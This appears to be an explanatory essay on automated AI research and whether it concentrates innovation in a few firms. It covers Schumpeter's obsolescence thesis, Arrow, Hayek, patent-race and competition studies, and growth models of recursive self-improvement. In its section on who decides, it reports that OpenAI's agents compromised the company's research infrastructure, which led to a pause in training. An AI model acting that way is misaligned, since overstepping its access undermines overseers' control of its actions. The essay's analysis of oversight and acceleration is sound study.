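# Automated AI research and the concentration of innovation inside a few firms

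## Schumpeter's prediction and the automation of AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Since 2025, frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general models of their time, have handed much of this work to software. They do it in-house, with their own staff and machines, instead of buying, licensing or learning the results from outside. Economists have argued for about a century over what follows when firms bring innovation in-house. A common starting point is Joseph Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), which predicted that large companies would turn innovation into routine work for salaried specialists and so make the independent entrepreneur unnecessary. Frontier companies now want software to do the specialists' work as well. Whether that would concentrate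 AI capability in a few firms depends on several separate claims that are easy to confuse.

### Schumpeter and the entrepreneur

Schumpeter (1883–1950) was an Austrian economist who took his doctorate in Vienna, served briefly as Austria's finance minister in 1919, spent some years in banking and worked at Harvard from 1932 until his death. The historian Thomas McCraw, in *The Creative Destroyer*, credits him with fifteen books and 148 articles and describes the 1942 book as his greatest popular success by far. It appeared three years after his 1,100-page study of business cycles, which reviewers had criticized harshly. Readers remember the 1942 book mostly for "creative destruction", the process in which new products and new kinds of firm replace old ones. The prediction about entrepreneurs comes later, in the chapter "Crumbling Walls".

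Schumpeter's prediction makes sense only with his own definition of "entrepreneur". In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1934), he defined enterprise as carrying out "new combinations" and the entrepreneur as whoever carries them out. *Schumpeter and the Obsolescence of the Entrepreneur* (Langlois, 2002) quotes his list of these combinations: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply, or a new organisation of an industry, such as the making or breaking of a monopoly. They can be modest, and *The Creative Response in Economic History* (Schumpeter, 1947) gives a brand of sausage as an example alongside Bessemer steel.

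This definition separates the entrepreneur from the inventor, the manager and the capitalist, although they often work together and one person sometimes fills several of these roles. The inventor has the technical idea, and the entrepreneur puts it to work in the economy, which Schumpeter called innovation. He thought Greek science probably contained everything necessary for a steam engine, but no Greek built one. The manager runs an existing business, so an entrepreneur who has built up a firm and settled down to running it is no longer an entrepreneur under this definition. The capitalist supplies the money and bears the risk. An entrepreneur doesn't have to be independent. A salaried employee can be one, and Schumpeter wrote in 1934 that this was becoming the rule. These distinctions matter for testing his claims, because patents record inventions rather than innovations, and counts of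 new companies miss entrepreneurs who are employees.

Schumpeter gave two main reasons why innovation needs a special kind of person. First, outside familiar routine, people lack the data on which they normally base decisions, so someone has to act on a guess. Second, other people resist innovation. Banks refuse to lend, customers refuse to buy, and occasionally someone attacks the person introducing a new machine.

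Schumpeter's prediction, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, was that both difficulties were fading. He wrote that "innovation itself is being reduced to routine", because teams of trained specialists could now calculate much of what once took a flash of genius. Consumers and producers had also become so used to a stream of new goods that they no longer objected to novelty itself, though he expected interests threatened by an innovation to go on resisting as long as capitalism lasted. He compared the entrepreneur to the military commander, whose presence on the battlefield had mattered in Napoleon's time but who had since become an office worker and was not always hard to replace.

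From this he concluded that the giant bureaucratic company first drives out small and medium-sized firms, and "in the end it also ousts the entrepreneur". He went on to argue that the business class, which renews itself by absorbing successful entrepreneurs, would lose its income and its purpose, and that capitalism would give way to socialism. That last step rests on his theory of social classes. The claim about entrepreneurs, which scholars call the obsolescence thesis, does not depend on it.

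Schumpeter's 1934 book, a translation of a German edition of 1926, already says that the entrepreneur loses importance as more things become calculable, and it makes the same military comparison. Langlois (2026) traces the idea back to an essay of 1920–21. His comparison of the texts makes it hard to believe, as some historians of technology have, that Schumpeter changed his mind after seeing American corporate laboratories in the 1930s. The thesis was a forecast based on a general view about the spread of rational calculation, not a finding about laboratories. Schumpeter was more careful in 1947 than in 1942, calling the decline of the entrepreneur "at present only an impression", which historians would have to establish or refute. Langlois thinks the forecast is wrong, arguing that calculation cannot replace practical knowledge of time and place.

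### How a company builds an AI model

A general AI model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them gradually, first to make the model good at predicting text and then to make it good at following instructions and solving problems. Training the largest models takes so much computing power, or compute, that companies test ideas on smaller ones first.

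Most of the research consists of adding one improvement after another to the next big model. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of its own laboratory, describes how researchers design a possible improvement, write evaluations (tests of how well a model performs) and build the software to try the improvement at scale. They watch training for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add the ideas that work to a main training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the whole process.

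OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by phase of research to see where machines had taken over. An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, running programs and using tools. The six phases come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The right-hand column combines accounts from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| Phase | What the work includes | Who does it, as of mid-2026 |
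|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | People, almost entirely |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | People set the goal; agents increasingly propose the experiments |
| Build | Code and datasets | Agents write most of the code at Anthropic, under human direction |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware | Agents increasingly monitor runs and fix faults |
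| Analyze | Making sense of experiments and models | Agents test and evaluate; people judge which results to trust |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Agent use is growing, as in every phase |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides the work more simply into engineering and research. In engineering, people give Claude a goal and no longer have to give it a method, and by May 2026 it had written more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. In research, Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals. In one project that spring, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

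Anthropic's explanation for why this much automation is possible closely resembles Schumpeter's argument in his 1942 book. The company argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that picture, though its account of what Claude cannot yet do is fairly frank. The likeness to Schumpeter is also limited, because his entrepreneur was the person who saw a possibility and forced it through, not the one who did the experiments. People at both companies still choose problems, judge results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model, and this work is closer to the entrepreneur's role than anything the agents have taken over. AI companies could automate nearly all of their laboratory work and still depend on a few entrepreneurs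 in Schumpeter's sense.

The term recursive self-improvement describes AI improving the process that builds its successors. Anthropic reserves it for the endpoint, a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. OpenAI writes of "full" recursive self-improvement, which implies that there are degrees of it. The broader usage is more helpful here because a company can gain an advantage from the process long before it is fully automated. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger idea, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power. That depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, which economists measure as the returns to research effort, or *r*. With AI research fully automated, progress speeds up if *r* is above one and slows down if it is below.

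A company has several reasons to want all six phases in-house. If any slow step can stall the rest, waiting for a supplier or negotiating a licence partway through delays the whole cycle. A company can also give its own researchers its newest model through internal deployment, which means using a model inside the company that made it, often before release. Anthropic's staff worked with Claude Mythos Preview before its public launch, so the company's research used a better tool than its customers could buy.

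Automated research is also expensive. In August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher by agent use used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, and few universities could match that for every member of staff. In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, a newsletter article on those figures, Zach Mink suggests that early access to models and large computing budgets could reinforce each other. Secrecy also makes methods harder to copy. OpenAI says that it wants to be open about its progress, but that it also has to protect security and proprietary information.

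### Five claims that make up the argument

Schumpeter's prediction that laboratories would make innovation routine leads to a world in which a few firms hold the most capable AI and outsiders can do little about it only if five claims are true.

1. *Firms can turn research into routine.* In AI this would mean that agents take an idea from proposal to tested result with little human judgement on the way. The claim is false, or at least incomplete, if good judgement about which problems to attack stays scarce and hard to teach, to people or to machines.

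2. *Routine research moves inside large firms.* Schumpeter expected as much in 1934, when he wrote that new combinations were becoming "the internal concern of one and the same economic body". But routine work is often the easiest kind to buy from someone else. Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people, each directing many agents, will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000, which sounds like good news for small firms unless the size that counts in AI is the size of the computing budget.

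3. *The gains stay with the firm that made them.* A spillover is the benefit that one firm's discovery brings to other firms, and spillovers work against this claim. Schumpeter's 1947 article has a nice example, a man who learns to make acceptable caviar from sawdust. He earns a surplus until other firms copy the method, and he will naturally try to put that day off "by means of patents and in other ways".

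4. *Rivals and newcomers cannot catch up.* Here the contest is between incumbents, the firms already established in a market, and entrants trying to get in. Keeping a method secret does not settle it, because a competitor can get to the same place by another road. Schumpeter was no help to believers in this claim: on McCraw's reading, he found the idea of a permanent monopoly ludicrous, especially in manufacturing.

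5. *Outsiders lose sight of the work and influence over it.* Outsiders here include regulators, academic scientists, independent testers and the public. What they stand to lose is oversight, the ability of people other than those doing the research to see it, judge it and stop or change it.

The claims support one another, but none strictly implies the next. Firms might make research completely routine, only for a start-up to do it just as well with agents for hire. A large laboratory might make most of the discoveries in its field while the profits go to former employees. A company might keep all its secrets and still lose its lead because a rival had a better idea.

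A later claim can also be true without all the earlier ones. Ten evenly matched companies could each keep their research private, and the public would see as little of it as if there were only one company. Conversely, a single dominant company could work with government inspectors on site. Evidence about one claim is therefore weak evidence about the claims next to it. For example, a historical record that supports claim 2 leaves claim 4 open.

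### What "concentration" can mean

Much of the disagreement about AI and concentration comes from using one word for three different things.

Concentration of innovation can mean that a few organisations do most of the inventing. Patent records and histories of laboratories provide evidence about concentration in this sense, though Schumpeter himself was interested in innovation rather than invention.

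Concentration can also mean that a few organisations hold the most capable systems and the means to improve them. This concentration of capability differs from a high share of sales, since one company can sell the most subscriptions while a competitor keeps a stronger model unreleased. Invention and capability can easily be concentrated to different degrees. University researchers may publish ideas that only a handful of companies have the computers to use, so capability is concentrated even though invention is widespread. Or one laboratory may do the inventing and then release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, which makes the capability widely available.

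In the remaining sense, concentration is about who decides which systems get built, when they go into use, and when the work should stop. Owning a company is different from deciding what it does. Schumpeter observed in 1934 that the average shareholder normally has no influence on the management of his company. A law could take these decisions away from AI companies without taking their models or computers. Automation could also reduce the number of people who decide without changing the number of firms. If agents do the work of hundreds of researchers, fewer people inside the company know enough about a project to object to it.

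By its own account, OpenAI decided for itself in July 2026 to pause one kind of training on its latest models after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It resumed two weeks later, after strengthening its controls. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants some of these decisions made outside the companies. He has called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown by AI companies, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

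## Economic theory on why innovation moves into large firms

Mandatory safety rules of the kind Pachocki wants matter most if frontier research stays inside a few companies. Economists have given three main reasons why innovation might concentrate in large firms. Innovation may come to depend on calculation, which big organisations do well. Ideas may be hard to buy, so firms have to produce their own. An established firm may also have more to gain from the next invention than a newcomer has. Other economists have objected to all three reasons, and automating research weakens some of their objections and strengthens others.

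### Can a firm calculate an innovation?

In his 1934 book, Schumpeter explained why entrepreneurs have to act on a guess. He wrote that carrying out a new plan and following a customary one were as different as "making a road and walking along it". Nobody can work out all the effects of a new venture beforehand, and even those that someone with unlimited time and money could discover mostly stay unknown in practice. Success therefore depends on intuition, by which he meant seeing a situation in a way that later proves right without being able to explain why. He thought careful preparation and a talent for logic could even lead to failure.

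The prediction also depends on people continuing to learn more about nature and society, so that they can calculate more things and the person who supplies the intuition matters less. Schumpeter used the comparison with the military commander for both halves of the argument, since a commander also has to act before knowing all the facts. By 1928 Schumpeter was describing progress as becoming "automatised".

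According to Langlois, Schumpeter thought that bold individuals suited the early period of capitalism and calculation the later one. Langlois's comparison of the texts counts against the view, held by many scholars, that there were "two Schumpeters", an early one who admired bold individuals and a late one who recanted. The thesis also concerns individuals rather than the role of entrepreneur, which Schumpeter wrote in 1949 could be filled by an organisation. His example was the US Department of Agriculture, which had introduced new farming methods.

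Langlois raises a more damaging objection, that Schumpeter conflated two kinds of knowledge. Some knowledge can be deduced from premises. A chess player with unlimited time could deduce the best move from the rules. Other knowledge comes only from experience, and much of it consists of habits and skills that people can't fully put into words. Schumpeter's own account of the entrepreneur depends on experience, because the only way to learn whether customers will want a new good is to offer it to them. Better calculation solves more problems like the chess player's, but customers' reactions still have to be learned from experience.

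Langlois accepts that firms organise research far more than they did in the nineteenth century, and he attributes this to the division of labour. Like Adam Smith, he thinks specialisation produces innovation by making people's ideas more diverse, not by making results predictable. He sketches this argument in the 2002 paper and leaves the full case to other work.

The line between routine and discovery is also less sharp than either man's wording implies. Winter (2004), in *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm*, a talk first circulated in 1968, imagines two orders from the top of a company. One is "Follow production plan B-17", which the factory carries out. In the other, a president who has read about advances in extreme cold asks the research director for a cheaper way to make popsicles, and nobody can say when that will produce anything, or what. Most techniques lie somewhere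 in between, partly known to the firm. Winter compares a technique to a cake recipe, which could in principle be explained to a computer, though it is much easier to teach a person to stir until the batter is thick than to spell that out for a computer.

In 1968 that was a good reason to expect machines to stay close to plan B-17. It is a weaker reason now that models learn from examples and pick up skills nobody wrote down. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the example of systems that extract workplace know-how from transcripts and eye-tracking records of experts at work.

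Erdélyi and Whitley (2019), in *Schumpeterian entrepreneurship as dual mediation between markets and between heterogeneous resources*, agree with Langlois that there was only one Schumpeter, but they see a further mistake in the idea of routine itself. Schumpeter defined entrepreneurship as breaking routines, and they argue that a company that makes a routine of this has only added another routine. They consider two possible defences of Schumpeter. One is that a corporation's money and marketing might substitute for an entrepreneur's persistence. The other is that large organisations produced well over half of new US patents, as the economist William Baumol pointed out in 1993. They reply to the second that patents count inventions, not innovations.

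Their paradox is a problem only for changes that make a laboratory's own procedure out of date. A laboratory can follow a fixed procedure for testing ideas and still be surprised by the results, just as an oil company can follow a fixed drilling procedure and still be surprised by what it finds.

Automated research gives a defender of Schumpeter a better reply to Langlois. Langlois thought calculation could not replace knowledge gained by trial, but a machine can try thousands of variations and keep what works, so a company with enough computing power can now produce that knowledge in bulk. On this view, Schumpeter was right that innovation would move into large firms but wrong about why. Large firms have the advantage because they can afford the most trials, and when trials are cheap they don't need to foresee the results. AI research suits this method well because researchers can score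 a small model quickly and try again.

However, a trial tests only the question that somebody chose, and people chose the question in Anthropic's project on weak models supervising stronger ones. Some of an entrepreneur's most important trials, such as a product launch or the main training run of a new model, also can't be repeated thousands of times. And if Smith was right about variety, a thousand copies of one model may be a poor substitute for a thousand people with different histories. Researchers have begun to measure how well agents choose problems. It seems fairly clear that automation overcomes Langlois's objection where a quick score can be trusted, which covers much of AI engineering, but that the objection still holds for choosing questions and guessing what customers will want.

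### Why ideas are hard to buy

Even if research became routine, a firm could pay someone else to do it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave the classic explanation of why this often fails. He treated invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Suppose a start-up finds a way to cut the cost of training a model and offers it to a large AI company. The company can't tell what the method is worth until the start-up explains it, and by then the company has the method and doesn't need to pay for it. Arrow thought that a buyer in this position might offer the average value of such ideas in the past, which would be too little for an unusually good one.

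A patent lets the owner of an idea reveal it and still forbid others to use it, but Arrow thought the protection would always be partial. If tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, everyone who uses the metal for that purpose is using the discovery, and so is the next researcher who tests related metals. No workable patent law could make them all pay. Using an idea in production also tends to reveal it, and employees who change firms take what they know with them. These leaks benefit society, which gains most when information is free, but they reduce the reward for producing it.

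Arrow gave two further reasons to expect research inside large firms. The first is that a corporation with many projects, each small compared with its revenue, can insure itself against their failure. Nobody else will insure a research project, because an insured researcher would have less reason to succeed. An AI company that runs thousands of small experiments can insure itself this way, but one that stakes much of its budget on a single training run cannot. The second reason is that research builds on earlier results. At each step a laboratory should choose what to try next based on everything anyone has found so far, and firms that keep secrets from one another can't do that. One large laboratory can pool its results. But Arrow also wanted a wide variety of studies at the start of any inquiry, when nobody knows which line is promising, and a single laboratory may not provide that variety.

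Sellers have ways around the information paradox. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of work on competition and innovation, points out that some methods need so much teaching that a buyer can't use them without the seller's help. He also describes James Anton and Dennis Yao's 1994 result that an inventor without a patent can threaten to license the method to the buyer's rivals. Suppose the method is worth 10 million dollars to a company that alone has it, and 4 million once a competitor has it too. A buyer who refuses to pay stands to lose 6 million, so it would rather pay 5 million. The threat only works if some competitor could use the method, so it gets weaker as an industry gets more concentrated.

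Arrow himself doubted that the firm had to be the basic unit of invention. He suspected that individual talent mattered more than the organisation, and suggested that if researchers could rent the equipment they needed, a much wider range of contracts with individuals would become possible. Rented computing power and AI agents come close to what he had in mind, but they favour small firms only while the owners of the best models and the largest data centres are willing to rent them out. A company that wants to keep a research advantage has a reason to hold back its newest model.

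Buying ideas also takes some skill. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, in papers from 1989 and 1990, called it absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, and that firms acquire much of it as a by-product of their own research. If a university publishes a better training method, for example, the spillover benefits mainly firms whose staff can understand the method, test it and fit it into what they already do. A firm that has stopped doing research may not recognise that the method is useful.

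Absorptive capacity explains why a firm needs some research of its own, but not why a few firms should do most of it. Ten medium-sized laboratories could each have enough capacity. AI agents may also reduce how much research a firm needs to do itself, because a small firm could pay for software that reads a published method and tries to reproduce it. This would work only for public methods, and the firm would still need the computing power to test them at a useful scale.

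### Local knowledge and central decisions

Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known reason to doubt that one organisation could run everything. He argued in a 1945 essay against central planning that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. It is spread among people on the spot, such as a shipper who fills steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, or someone who knows of spare stock to draw on when supplies are interrupted. Much of it would be out of date by the time anyone reported it. Langlois draws on Hayek to argue that an economy run by bureaucracies would lose much of its power to innovate. Large corporations have the same problem on a smaller scale.

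Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask how the argument changes if AI can collect local knowledge and process it centrally. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. All three make efforts that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. How hard they try depends partly on what they could earn if cooperation broke down, which depends on who owns the cafés.

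If a café manager's knowledge can't be recorded, local ownership is better, as Hayek concluded. Under central ownership, the manager would have nothing to fall back on and would make less effort, while headquarters would gain nothing from owning a café that is useless without the knowledge. If AI can record the knowledge, headquarters can own it along with the café. The better arrangement then depends on λ, the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α, the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could earn alone. With the model's bargaining rule, a manager's incentive includes a term of λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive, and produces more overall, whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If a manager could earn a fifth of the uncoordinated return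 alone, central ownership is better only if coordination raises that return by more than 60%.

In another version of the model, headquarters can handle only some of the cafés at once. With ten cafés and the same fifth, if headquarters can handle two cafés, central ownership is sure to win only if coordination multiplies returns more than sixfold. That threshold falls to about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five, and about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI matters here because it raises the number of cafés headquarters can handle.

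Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and decided centrally what each would stock. The share of US retail sales going to the four largest firms rose from under 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. These cases fit the model, but many other things changed in retailing over those decades, and the figures measure sales rather than the ability to invent. The most direct AI example is discouraging so far, since a small shop failed to make a profit when Anthropic let a language model make its main decisions.

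The model is also of little use for explaining innovation itself, because it assumes the cafés already exist and covers only who should control them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation. They expect people to keep an advantage in rare cases with little data, and they note that laws may require human judgement. If an AI system can give a local manager the knowledge that headquarters has, some cafés could do without a headquarters, although they think the gains from coordination will usually be larger. For an AI company, the model is most useful for explaining why a few people at the top, with agents summarising every project, might take over decisions that research teams used to make.

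### Who gains most from the next invention

A firm with the money to innovate may not have a reason to. Its incentive depends on what would happen if it did nothing. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year and would earn 160 with a new technology.

A monopolist that earns a profit of 100 and could earn 160 with a new technology gains only 60 from inventing it, if no rival can threaten its position, because the new profit replaces the old one. A newcomer who took the whole market would gain the full 160. Arrow concluded that monopoly weakens the incentive to invent, which economists now call the replacement effect. The newcomer earns less than 160 if the improvement is small enough that the old technology still limits the price. Even then, Arrow proved that an inventor selling to a competitive industry gains more than the monopolist would, at least for inventions that cut costs.

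The replacement effect gets smaller relative to the value of the invention as that value grows. If the new technology were worth 1,000, a monopolist whose existing business was worth 100 would gain 900, and a newcomer would gain 1,000. A company that expects automated research to be worth many times its present business therefore has little reason to hold back to protect that business. Arrow also defined monopoly narrowly, as an industry that nobody else can enter. He regarded a firm with a temporary lead, which the next innovator could overtake, as closer to competition. Schumpeter's successful innovators were mostly in that position, so Arrow's result is a weaker refutation of Schumpeter than it first appears.

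In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analyzed a monopolist threatened by a new entrant. Suppose a rival is certain to enter with a new technology unless the incumbent gets it first, and that the two would then share the market, with profits of 50 for the incumbent and 70 for the rival. If the incumbent gets the technology first, it earns 160 instead of 50, a gain of 110, while the rival would gain only 70 by entering. The incumbent gains more because a monopolist earns 160, while two competing firms earn only 120 between them. It will therefore outspend the rival on research and keep its monopoly.

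| Threat to the incumbent | Its profit if it does not innovate | Its gain from innovating | Newcomer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (newcomer's gain is for a market it could take whole) | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Rival certain to enter and share the market | 50 | 110 | 70 |
| One chance in four that a rival takes the whole market | 75 | 85 | 160 |
| Rival certain to take the whole market | 0 | 160 | 160 |

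*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) reached the opposite conclusion from Gilbert and Newbery, for a reason the table's third row shows in simplified form. Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends enough will get the invention. Reinganum made success uncertain, so the incumbent might keep earning its old profit for a while even if it did little research. This weakens the threat and restores the replacement effect. In her model, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and patents the invention less than half the time. But if the newcomer can only share the market, then with the table's numbers the incumbent's gain exceeds the rival's once the chance of entry is above one in five.

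Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, questioned another assumption, that nobody can resell a patent. If resale is possible, a rival that is better at research always wins the race. In the example above, it could then sell the patent to the incumbent at any price between 70 and 110, and both would be better off. Capability can therefore become concentrated even when research is not, if incumbents can buy what newcomers invent, though competition authorities may forbid the purchase.

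All of these race models assume that only one firm can win the prize, usually a patent. AI companies instead keep many of their methods secret, which leaves competitors free to discover them independently. The pre-emption argument would fit AI much better if an early lead in automated research sped up the next improvement for the leader alone. Whether it does depends on how quickly returns to research effort fall and how much of the leader's knowledge leaks out.

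Gilbert's survey gives another reason size matters when innovators don't get exclusive rights. A firm that can't sell its improvement can use it only on its own output, so the improvement is worth more to a bigger producer. A method that cuts training costs by a tenth saves 100 million dollars for a company that spends a billion on training, and one million for a company that spends ten million. Gilbert found modest support for this pattern in studies of process improvements. For new products, he found little evidence that monopoly or high concentration helps innovation, and some that competition does. AI research produces both, since a better training method is a process and the resulting model is a product. Gilbert also cites John Sutton's work on fixed costs. If entering an industry takes a huge investment that a firm can't recover, only a few firms can earn enough to justify it, however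 strong or weak their incentives to innovate.

### Success, size and competition

A small early advantage can also grow without any firm planning it. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter showed this with the computer simulations collected in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). The simulated firms follow rules of thumb, such as spending a fixed amount on research per unit of capital, rather than working out the best strategy. What they find is partly luck. A firm that finds a better technique earns more and invests the profit in growing. It then spends more on research, which improves its chance of the next find. Firms that start out equal in size and ability grow apart, and the industry can become concentrated.

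In the simulations, concentration rose less when imitation was easy and when large firms held back from expanding to avoid pushing prices down. Firms that only copied sometimes did better than firms that paid for original research. The question for AI companies is therefore how quickly others can copy a method. We can't learn this from the simulations, because Nelson and Winter set the ease of copying themselves. The simulations did show that a large firm's long record of innovation tells us little about whether its size caused the innovation.

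*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) examines how competition and innovation are related across industries. It covers 311 companies on the London stock exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. The sample consisted of firms whose names began with A to L, plus all the large spenders on research. The paper measures innovation by counting US patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often. It measures competition as one minus the average profit margin, so an industry with no profit above its costs scores 1. Innovation rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, roughly a 5% margin, and then fell, forming an upside-down U. The result held when the paper used privatisations, the European single market and the rulings of Britain's competition authority to separate the effect of competition on innovation from the effect of innovation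 on competition.

In this theory, the effect of competition on innovation depends on how far apart the firms' technologies are. When two rivals have similar technology, more competition reduces their current profits by more than it reduces the profits they would earn after pulling ahead, so both do more research. A firm that is far behind already earns little, so more competition mainly reduces its reward for catching up, and it does less research. When competition is weak, level rivals have little reason to pull ahead, so many industries stay level and more competition raises innovation. When competition is strong, one firm tends to pull ahead, so most industries come to have a leader and a laggard, and more competition lowers innovation.

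Later tests cast doubt on the inverted U as a general pattern. FORRT's *Competition and Innovation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2011 recheck by Juan Correa, who found that the inverted U did not hold. Hashmi's *Competition and Innovation* (2013) found that innovation fell slightly as competition rose among American manufacturing firms. Correa and Ornaghi's *Competition & Innovation* (2014) also used American manufacturing data but found faster progress in more competitive industries, measured by either patents or productivity. A study of Japanese industry from 1964 to 2006, also titled *Competition and Innovation*, reproduced the inverted U in the full data but found it fragile once the slope could differ between decades and industries.

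Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalyzed the British data and fixed several statistical weaknesses. He put the probability that innovation rises and then falls as competition increases at over 99%, but only by assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. He was also uneasy about comparing patents with profits from the same year, without allowing for a delay. Two studies of American manufacturing point in opposite directions, so it would be unwise to use the curve to choose the right amount of competition for an industry that none of these researchers studied.

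The curve would be hard to apply to frontier AI anyway. Three companies that all sold below cost would score above 1, the value for perfect competition, simply because none of them made a profit. The explanation behind the curve is more useful here. If the leading AI companies are nearly level, competition should push them all to do more research, including research by machines. It may do the opposite for companies well behind the leaders. The industry could then spend more on research while fewer firms stay close to the front. Aghion and colleagues predicted this kind of widening gap, and in their British data the average technological distance between leaders and followers did grow with competition.

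## Models of AI that speeds up its own development

A company that finds a better way to train AI can use the improved AI to find the next improvement. Patent race models in economics lack this feedback, because in them winning one race does not make a firm better at research. Economists and AI researchers have now written models that include it. Most represent the whole field as a single developer and are used to study whether progress would speed up. Only a few include several firms, so we know much less about whether the leader would widen its lead.

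### When research feeds on itself

Most of this work builds on a model of growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which researchers produce ideas and each idea makes the next one harder to find. Applied to AI, the model tracks algorithmic efficiency, written A, which rises when companies need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. Reaching the standard of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, took about 700 times less training time in 2026 than in 2019, so A rose 700-fold on that measure. In Jones's equation,

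growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time A doubles, so growth keeps slowing when the number of researchers is fixed.

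Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the step many modellers take next, which is to assume that software does all the research. The number of researchers is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by A, because an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many copies on the same chips. Replacing L with C × A makes the growth rate δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). Progress now speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if their ratio, r = λ/β, is above one. With λ at 1 and β at 0.7, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 23%. With β at 1.3, each doubling cuts it by 19%. Ord thinks the model may understate what could happen, because a higher A means more researchers but not cleverer ones.

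*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the present situation, in which people and software do the research together. The model uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the pace of discovery in two ways. They change it directly, since new methods build on old ones but easy ideas get used up. They also produce more capable AI models, which help to find the next algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues call this second effect the core feedback loop, and its strength is the product of the elasticities along it.

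Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more efficiency raises the pace of discovery by 0.4% directly. Suppose it also raises capability by 2%, and that each 1% of capability raises the pace by 0.2%. The total elasticity is 0.4 plus 2 × 0.2, or 0.8. The growth rate of efficiency is the pace of discovery divided by existing efficiency, so it falls when 1% more efficiency raises the pace by only 0.8%. If each 1% of capability raised the pace by 0.35% instead, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate with no growth in staff or computing power. In older industries such as agriculture and semiconductors, where only the direct effect operates, the total is well below one.

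Cunningham and colleagues then put real figures into a rearranged version of this condition. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many tests. They set the return to research at one because algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year. In Epoch's data, a tenfold increase in effective computing power goes with about 15 more points on the index. From these two figures, they calculate that acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

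They estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025, and Anthropic's staff guessed in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The survey answers are probably too high, which would make the true figure lower still, though an average over the whole period also hides any recent rise.

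The threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Estimates range from about threefold a year for the main phase of training to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If I put tenfold into the same formula and leave research effort tripling, the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than that too, which would push the threshold back up. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and meant as a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

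### The estimates for full automation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, examine a later stage, when software does all the research. They take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates in that paper, for three branches of AI research, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They are very uncertain. In one branch the 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 2.7, and only one of the three intervals lies entirely above one.

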